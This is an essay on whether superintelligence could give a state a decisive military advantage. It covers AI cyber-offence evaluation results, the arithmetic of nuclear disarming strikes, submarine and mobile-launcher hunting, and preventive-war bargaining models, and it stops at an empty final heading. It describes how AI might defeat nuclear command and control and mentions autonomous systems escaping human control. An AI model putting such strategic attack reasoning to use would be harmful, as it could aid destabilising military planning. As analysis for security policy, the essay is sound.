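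The first problem Mitre describes is the "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a large first-mover advantage. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyber counterattack. In a talk that June, summarised in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he added tools that accurately predict the outcome of complex scenarios, and said no such tools existed yet. Amadori and colleagues draw further examples from the RAND paper and Aschenbrenner, including tightly coordinated drone swarms and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy.

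Mitre calls the second problem "systemic shifts". AI might change whether it works better to hide or to search, to have precise weapons or numerous ones, and to command centrally or locally. A state whose forces suit the old conditions could fall behind its rivals even if nobody invented a wonder weapon.

The other three problems are non-experts who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own beyond human control, and a race in which fear of a rival's breakthrough leads to conflict. Mitre warns that progress on one problem may worsen another. For example, if the Pentagon shared a powerful model with many allies, they could adopt it sooner, but thieves would have more places to steal it from. His testimony identifies problems planners should consider but doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is.

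### What a wonder weapon would require

A wonder weapon is possible only if the enemy has a weakness that greater intelligence can find and exploit, and the weapon must work against nearly everything the enemy could use to retaliate. Suppose the enemy has 50 separate cyber units and a strike has a 98% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the strike disables all 50 only about 36% of the time. Exploiting a flaw in software that all the units share could make complete success more likely, but it would also make complete failure more likely, because the enemy could fix the flaw before the strike.

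The attacker must also be confident beforehand that the attack will succeed. It can rehearse on a copy of the enemy's systems, but the copy is only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about them, and rehearsing on the real systems could reveal the weapon. The enemy must also have no other way to retaliate, such as missiles it may still have after losing its cyber forces.

Finally, the owner needs to build enough of the weapon before rivals catch up. The atomic bomb came close to being a wonder weapon against Japan, which had no bomb and no defence. But the United States still had fewer than 20 bombs at the end of 1947, which is one reason its monopoly gave it so little control over the Soviet Union.

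Superintelligence could make some of these conditions easier to meet. It might design a different attack for each of the 50 units, so that they would not need to share a flaw, or it might need far fewer rehearsals than human planners. But if it knew little about the enemy's hidden systems, it would still be guessing, and leaders would have to decide how far to trust its guesses before approving the strike.

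### Help for non-experts

Mitre fears that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains step by step to an untrained person how to make a dangerous weapon. People can already find much scientific information, but a mentor could also put it in context and answer questions when something went wrong.

Mitre adds that building a weapon of mass destruction takes more than knowing how. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, though it later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. The biological failures are less reassuring about the future, because expert advice from an AI might have helped the group overcome its mistakes. Mitre also expects AI agents to do some of the tasks and other technologies to make the practical work easier.

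### Cyber operations

An AI that is good at hacking could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, break in and wait for orders. In a war, it might blind an air-defence system or send fuel to the wrong base. Copies of the AI could work on thousands of targets at once, while skilled human teams are scarce. The damage may be temporary, though. If an air-defence network fails for six hours, the attacker gains only if its aircraft are ready to fly during that time.

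The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models carry out simulated attacks on company networks. Its results improved a great deal in 2026:

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
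| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The next best model averaged 16. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.

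Zero Energy is a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and again no human team defended the network.

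On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. In the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The classification is OpenAI's own, but AISI's December result makes it more credible.

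None of this shows that the models could defeat a defended military network. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed only about 3% of the time. With a 2% chance per step, the attacker would succeed about half the time. AISI's tests don't measure how well the models avoid detection, so they can't show which figure is more realistic. Armed forces also keep some systems off the internet, use equipment that outsiders can't easily practise on, and train people to carry on when computers fail.

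Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the December result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did things it had not seen before, including original security research.

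The trend in AI cyber capability probably matters more than any one result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, the estimated doubling time was eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

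### Intelligence, planning and command

AI can search satellite images, intercepted messages and sensor readings for likely targets and suggest what to do about them. A commander then chooses a plan, and forces carry it out. If AI cuts the analysis from six hours to a few minutes but the aircraft still need two hours to arrive, the whole process takes about two hours instead of eight.

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning and training. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted in 2024 to propose courses of action and analyse adversaries. Britain has tried language models in training simulations, and China treats AI in military planning as a national priority. These systems advise officers, and their use is not evidence that a much more capable system would win wars.

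Pruet and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could bring a military advantage by planning further ahead. They describe an AI's planning depth as the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably work out. Many military plans contain traps, which are moves that look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. For example, an army might advance along an undefended road and find, five decisions later, that all its fuel has to come over one bridge, which the enemy destroys. A planner that looks three decisions ahead would take the road, while one that looks six ahead would avoid it and could set the same trap for someone else. A small gain in planning depth could therefore make a large difference if it lets one side see traps that the other can't.

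War is harder to calculate than chess, however, because each side hides its forces and may act foolishly. A wrong first guess about the enemy can spoil every later step of a plan, no matter how far ahead it extends. Better planning would also do little for an army without fuel, ammunition or troops.

Better sensors and analysis would make it harder to hide. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces from patterns in how they operate. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects camouflage, decoys and deception to become more valuable as the battlefield becomes more transparent. An enemy that learned how the AI identified targets could build cheap decoys to fool it.

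AI might also speed up fighting until people can't follow it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre discusses a "battlefield singularity", in which machines come to make the decisions in large-scale war. A state that kept people in charge of every decision could then lose to a faster opponent, but removing them would leave nobody to stop a mistaken attack in time.

### Autonomous weapons and automated production

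An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its own targets once someone switches it on. One operator could therefore launch hundreds of them, and they could keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Cheap drones already threaten much more expensive equipment. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the United States is especially vulnerable because its forces rely heavily on costly aircraft carriers, fighters and missile defences. The United States leads in AI, but it may also have the most to lose from cheap AI weapons.

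Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report that he wrote with six colleagues, examines quantity against quality as one of four contests that AI could change. In a scenario from the report that ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes, 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War, evidently that of the engineer Frederick Lanchester. If every drone can attack any enemy drone, the fighting strength of a force is

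q × N²

where N is the number of drones and q is the effectiveness of each. Numbers count twice because a larger force both inflicts more losses and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force of 300 drones would therefore need each to be about ten times as effective to match 950 cheap ones. The rule stops working if the smaller side has a weapon that destroys dozens of drones at once.

Aschenbrenner takes this much further and imagines billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Superintelligence could design the drones and run the factories, but someone would first have to build the factories, mines and chemical plants. A billion drones each carrying one kilogram of explosive would need a million tonnes of it, and trucks, ships or aircraft would have to bring the drones within range. If robots could build more robots, production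 might eventually grow very fast, but the first factories would take time to build, and rivals might see them from space.

Energy needs would also limit these advantages. A superintelligence would probably need a data centre, so a small drone would have to carry a much weaker AI or depend on a radio link that the enemy could jam. Data centres need a steady supply of power and can't move, which makes them and their power lines obvious targets. Better batteries, which Pruet and colleagues include among potentially disruptive technologies, would let drones fly further but would not protect the data centres.

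### Faster weapons research

Pruet and colleagues calculate that if AI made one area of military research ten times as fast from 2030, armed forces would face a century's worth of progress by 2040. A warship can take more than ten years to plan and build and then serve for several decades, so one ordered today might enter service in conditions its designers had not planned for. The most serious examples concern nuclear forces, but new coatings could also make aircraft harder to detect, and new mathematics could break an enemy's codes.

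AI might also discover things that another state has kept secret. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, and hid it for years until outside researchers independently invented and published it. Pruet and colleagues expect that a sufficiently good AI could work out some technical secrets in the same way, without spying. This would make it harder for the leading state to keep a new weapon to itself. But research inside a data centre gives outsiders little to observe, so rivals might have no warning of it.

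Outspending other countries on research has not protected the United States from surprises. In 2016, it spent more than seven times as much on defence research as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Yet the war in Ukraine showed how cheap unmanned systems could threaten the large platforms that American forces depend on. Superintelligence might produce a much larger research lead, but the research would still have to address the right problems.

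### From invention to a usable force

Suppose AI designs a new missile interceptor in a week instead of three years. The army then needs six months for test flights and a year to set up production, so the first interceptors arrive after about 18 months. If a rival gets the same AI seven months later and works at the same speed, its first interceptors arrive seven months after the leader's. By then, a leader making 100 a month has about 700. The rival also has a year or more between the leader's first test flights and first deliveries to look for a countermeasure.

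Superintelligence could shorten these stages with simulations and automated factories, but militaries have good reasons to test weapons. In the 1930s, the US Navy did very little live testing of its new Mark 14 torpedo. After the US entered the Second World War, submarine crews found that the torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to correct all the faults. A simulation could miss a similar fault if its designers, human or artificial, made a wrong assumption.

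Militaries also need time to buy the weapons and learn to use them. Governments sign contracts slowly, and soldiers have to practise with new equipment and replace old habits. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that the speed of adoption could decide the next conflict, because private companies develop much of the technology and outsiders can obtain it too.

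Mitre bases a similar view on *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an armed force has to reorganise to use it. An expensive innovation that requires major changes can therefore give a lasting advantage to the few states that master it, while the first user of a cheap one that fits existing habits soon loses its advantage.

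The aircraft carrier, one of Horowitz's cases, shows the difference between inventing a weapon and learning to use it. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. For years, most admirals expected carriers to scout for battleships and protect them. The American and Japanese navies experimented with using carriers as the main striking force. In a 1929 exercise, the American carrier Saratoga left the battleships behind and made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the United States then rebuilt its fleet around carriers. The American advantage in carriers has lasted, partly because few countries can afford the ships, aircraft and years of training.

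Under Horowitz's theory, a lead in cyber weapons would probably fade quickly, since software is cheap to copy. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, though it couldn't say whether they would match the latest jumps as quickly. A lead in AI-run command might last longer, because adopting it would require generals to give up authority and whole armies to retrain. Superintelligence could help with that change by running millions of simulated exercises in the time navies once took to hold one, but its owner would still have to believe the results and act on them.

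The enemy would also adapt. When jamming in Ukraine cut the radio links to drones, both armies began flying drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables. Burdette and his colleagues think US forces should use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception and cyber resilience. They also recommend mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and junior officers decide how to reach it. Such forces could keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters, so they might be hard to defeat with a single wonder weapon.

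### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is the effort needed for a successful attack relative to the effort needed to stop it. Mitre thinks a million expert-level AI programmers could upset this balance in cyberspace. Defenders have to protect every important system all the time, because an attacker needs only one way in and can choose when to strike.

But defenders can use the same programmers. They own the source code, so they can look for flaws before they release a product, and one correction can protect every user. AISI reports that defenders have already used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that a British government centre is testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because artificial tests give a limited picture of real use. If companies give defenders access to a powerful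 model before attackers can get an equivalent one, the defenders have time to correct the flaws they find with it.

Finding a software flaw helps defenders only if someone installs the fix. Haigh urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair or monitor. Few organisations work that fast, and a ship at sea or a radar with thirty-year-old software may be unable to. Attackers could therefore benefit more at first, for a period that depends as much on maintenance as on AI, even if better software eventually favours defenders.

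Defenders have a harder task in biology than in cybersecurity. They can copy a software fix to every computer with little effort, but they have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, although making one is also difficult. States have a reason for restraint, because a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. That risk may do little to deter a terrorist group that does not expect to survive.

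AI could help defenders design vaccines faster. The ultraviolet lamps that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend could slow an airborne outbreak before a vaccine was ready. But governments would have to install the lamps in millions of buildings before an attack, and a better AI model would not do that work.

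## Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival

A state that falls far behind in AI may still have missiles that can destroy its rival's cities. The hardest test of any claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage is second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Leaders who stand to lose several cities can't simply dictate terms, however large their economy or good their drones.

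The political scientist James Fearon defends this view in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" (September 2025), his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Until nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's population. Nuclear missiles removed that step, as Thomas Schelling explained in 1966. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade.

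Fearon compares conventional conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

This protection covers only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025) for *Foreign Affairs*, gave the example of Russia in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, they noted, but Russia can still raise the risk of escalation when the United States presses it on something it cares about enough.

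To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or stop the launch order from reaching the enemy's forces. Partial success at several of these could also be enough.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and on average one launcher survives.

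| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attack that seems almost perfect against one launcher is therefore a bad gamble against 100. Decoys lower the chance of success further. If the attacker's AI recognises each real launcher only 99% of the time, and the attack destroys 99% of those it recognises, the chance of destroying all 100 falls to about 13%. Building and dispersing another 100 launchers instead of using decoys would have the same effect.

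These figures depend heavily on the assumption that launchers fail independently. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers use the same radio receiver, and the attacker has found a flaw in it. The attack has a 99% chance of disabling every launcher and a 1% chance of disabling none. One launcher still survives on average, but complete success is now much more likely. A superintelligence that wanted to disarm a rival would therefore do better to look for a common flaw than to hunt launchers one by one. This is a good reason for a state to keep different kinds of forces. The United States has silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and few flaws would affect all of them.

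Experts also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to reduce damage makes American threats more credible. If that view is right, AI could shift power between nuclear states without making a perfect strike possible, though a leader would still have to be willing to lose two cities.

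### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining weak signals from sonar, from instruments that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could add data.

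The main difficulty in finding submarines is the size of the ocean. If one drone could watch 100 square miles, it would take 200,000 drones to cover 20 million square miles. An economy that could build the billions of drones Aschenbrenner imagines could build that many, but it would have to keep them powered and in contact, some of them in waters its enemy patrols. The enemy could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

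Missing one submarine could be disastrous, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Britain also has much less redundancy than some other nuclear powers. It relies entirely on submarines and often has only one on patrol, so an attacker might have to find just one moving target.

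Russia and China use mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles. Crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An AI trained on pictures of the trucks, some of which China displays in parades, could greatly narrow the search.

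However, the attacker has to know where a launcher will be when the warhead lands. A truck travelling at 60 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples both figures, although a launcher confined to roads has fewer places to go. Defenders don't need advanced AI to move their launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention nets over roads, dummy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites that search for launchers.

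### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Land-based missiles travel at roughly 20 times the speed of sound and take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defender has to detect them, predict their paths and hit them. AI could speed up the calculations and help design lighter interceptors, but telling warheads from decoys is harder. Space has no air to slow a light decoy down, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the attacker can make the two look similar to radar and heat sensors. AI would need good data on real decoys to tell the difference, but rivals can hide their designs or stage misleading tests.

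In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence in April 2024, when it and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. But defending a small country against slower weapons is much easier than defending a continent against a full Russian attack. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

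Missile defence would be more useful after a disarming strike than by itself. In the example of 100 launchers, suppose each carries one warhead and has a 1% chance of surviving the strike, and defences stop 90% of the warheads launched in response. The defences raise the chance that no warhead gets through from 37% to about 90%. This increase is the best quantitative argument for taking combined attacks seriously. But if the strike missed a submarine with 200 warheads, about 20 would still get through on average.

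A state that feared such a defence could build more missiles and decoys, both of which may be cheaper than interceptors. It could also deliver nuclear weapons by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance. Drug smugglers regularly get past border controls, and an attacker could probably never be sure it had found every device.

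### Disrupting command and control

A nuclear force also needs sensors to detect an attack, leaders to decide on a response, and communications to carry the order. In the United States, this network has more than 150 systems. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken it. An attacker might blind the warning sensors or delay an order long enough to destroy the weapons.

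The delay would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with a physical attack. The attacker would also have to disable many separate systems at once, some of them not connected to outside networks. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon suggests keeping orders secure by combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

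Rehearsing on a copy of the enemy's nuclear network would be especially unreliable because such networks are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Testing on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

A country may be able to retaliate even after its leaders are killed. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. These arrangements make a strike on the leadership less tempting, but they also leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch.

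### Why analysts disagree

Fearon concludes that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to give anyone high confidence that a disarming strike against well-prepared forces would succeed. He bases this on limits that more intelligence would not remove. For example, if a general privately flips a coin to choose a route, an AI can't predict the result without physical information it doesn't have. A disarming strike also involves thousands of uncertain steps and happens only once, unlike air traffic control, which operators can test and improve every day.

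Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, meaning no computer could do it in a usable time. He also expects AI to help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist on intractability.

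Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with much of Fearon's case but emphasize speed more. If AI improves faster than states can adapt their forces, those forces may be vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors but might miss that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Even then, a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested claim that the AI had found all of the rival's nuclear forces. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would accept an attack.

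Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrents as well. Besides better sensors and missile defences, he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into enemy territory and sabotage the nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. The comparison shows how much a lead can matter on a battlefield, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also doesn't explain how the drones would be powered, stay hidden and act together, or what the enemy would do in the meantime.

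The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that new technology is making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable, even without superintelligence. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Accurate missiles make hardened shelters such as concrete silos less protective, and better remote sensing makes weapons harder to hide, according to an abstract from King's College London. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

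Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at MIT, objected to a related article by Lieber and Press. Carr and MacDonald accepted that many technologies were improving but wanted much stronger evidence that a dramatically new era had begun. More recently, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) has made a case similar to Lieber and Press's about a large lead in AI.

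Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". On this view, people can't foresee what it could do. Rendall and colleagues compare us to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that we can't have a useful discussion about policy if we assume a superintelligence can do anything physics permits. He adds that racing for such powers would not even make sense, because we could not safely trust our own government with them.

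Rendall and colleagues rightly answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, but our ignorance doesn't make success likely either. The superintelligence's owner would share that ignorance and might have no way to check the system's assurance that a strike would work.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how often AI loses track of real targets. A navy could test this by having an AI search for the navy's own submarines, whose positions it knows, while their crews did everything they could to escape. An army could do the same with mobile launchers and decoys. A 90% success rate would be far too low for a disarming strike. Testers would also need to find out whether failures were independent, since a single storm or software fault could hide many launchers at once.

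The test for missile defence would be how well interceptors cope with decoys their designers have never seen. A government could test its command and control by letting AI attack a faithful copy of its own network. The time states take to adapt also matters. If they can fix a weakness in a year, an attacker with a six-month lead may have time to exploit it, but one that needs three years to build its weapons does not.

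Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine hid short-range drones in trucks near Russian air bases in June 2025 and launched them by remote control. By Ukrainian assessments, the drones destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers and damaged a total of 41 aircraft. The attack showed that cheap weapons could surprise one part of a major nuclear force. But it did not hit Russia's submarines or mobile launchers, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could disarm the whole force at once.

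No exercise can rehearse a complete strike, and governments would keep the most important results secret, so a lack of public breakthroughs is only weak evidence that nuclear forces are safe. Tests of current AI also can't show what a superintelligence might invent. A mathematical result like the one Geist proposes could be more decisive, because it would apply to any computer, but only if the mathematical problem matched the military one. For now, Fearon has the better argument about large, varied arsenals whose owners have years to adapt. His case is weaker for small arsenals and for an intelligence explosion that takes months.

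### The danger of believing that forces are vulnerable

In March 2025, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect states to take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. States may take the same risks if they merely believe it does. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, about AI. In an extreme case, a frightened state might start a preventive war.

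More often, the rival would probably change how it handles its weapons. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That protects the missiles but leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. If a policy carried a 1% risk of a mistaken launch each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 40%.

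A government that expects to lose contact with its forces might also give local commanders authority to launch. This makes a strike on the leadership less useful, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Other precautions have similar drawbacks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to find but harder to call back.

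Another response is to build more weapons. A state that wants 20 launchers to survive an attack needs 200 if it expects to lose 90% of them, and 400 if it expects to lose 95%. Its rivals will see the additional weapons and may not believe they are only for retaliation. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025) warns of a new arms race and less stable crises if a great power pursues deterrence by denial, which means convincing opponents that their attacks would fail.

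Finally, a state might automate part of the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. Several countries, including the United States and China, have given assurances that people will stay in control, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would keep to this in a crisis. An automated system can't be bribed, and it can act after its owners are dead. But it may reproduce human biases from its training data, miss something a person would notice, or be deceived by an enemy. Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person has the time and confidence to overrule the machine, as Petrov did.

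## Why a race could lead to war or to loss of control

In a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself makes another less safe, and the other's response can leave the first less safe too. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre whose AI looks for flaws in the software of American power grids. China can't see what the AI is working on, and the same AI could look for flaws in Chinese grids. China then builds a similar data centre, which alarms the Americans just as much. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI is especially hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a program that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker.

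An arms race doesn't have to end in war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without fighting each other directly. A race leads to deliberate war only if at least one side comes to prefer fighting to any deal it expects the other to keep.

### Why a rising state can't reassure its rival

Because war is destructive, two states should both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that fighting would produce. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) gives reasons why they sometimes fail to. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. Another is that a state that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is called the commitment problem. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) shows that a large, rapid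 shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong each one is.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control of a sea route. Both value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so holding the route forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If one state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war today, it expects 6 from fighting, minus the cost of the war.

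Its rival is building an AI that will cut this chance to 0.1 by next year. Any later deal will reflect the new balance, so the declining state will then get about a tenth of the benefits, worth 1 in total. For now, the rival can offer at most all of this year's benefit, which is also worth 1. Peace is worth at most 1 + (0.9 × 1), or 1.9, so the declining state prefers war whenever its losses from fighting would be less than 4.1.

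War now would leave both states worse off than an equal split. If each side lost 2 by fighting, the declining state would expect to end up with 4 and the rising state with 2, whereas an equal split forever would give each of them 5. But a year later the rising state would expect 9 − 2 = 7 from a war, so it would have good reason to demand more than half. The declining state can foresee this, and no court could enforce the original deal.

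The larger the shift in power, the more costly a war the declining state will accept. It prefers war when the cost is below 5 − 9q, where q is its chance of winning next year and afterwards. If its chance falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, war has to cost less than 0.5 to be worthwhile. This is why people who study war worry more about an intelligence explosion than about steady progress.

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Some historians explain Germany's decisions in 1914 this way. Many of its leaders expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by 1917 and thought war would be harder to win after that.

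### How nuclear retaliation reverses the result

Suppose nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on the attacker, ten times the value of the sea route. A chance of retaliation above 4.1% then makes war worse than peace for the attacker, even if the fighting itself causes it no losses. Nuclear forces that would survive an attack also make peace more attractive to a declining state, because they let it keep some bargaining power. If these forces guaranteed the state half of the later benefits instead of a tenth, a 0.5% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it from attacking.

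The reversal depends on how bad the declining state expects its future to be. The state might think superintelligence will soon disable its nuclear forces and let the rival overthrow its government, which it counts as a loss of 20. Peace would then be worth 1 − 18 = −17. War would be worth 6 − 8 = −2 before subtracting losses from the fighting itself, since a defeat would bring the same loss of 20. The state would accept fighting losses of up to 15, or a 15% chance of nuclear retaliation. The numbers are invented, but they show how a belief in decisive strategic advantage could make a nuclear power willing to run risks it would normally refuse. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

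### Whether a state would really attack

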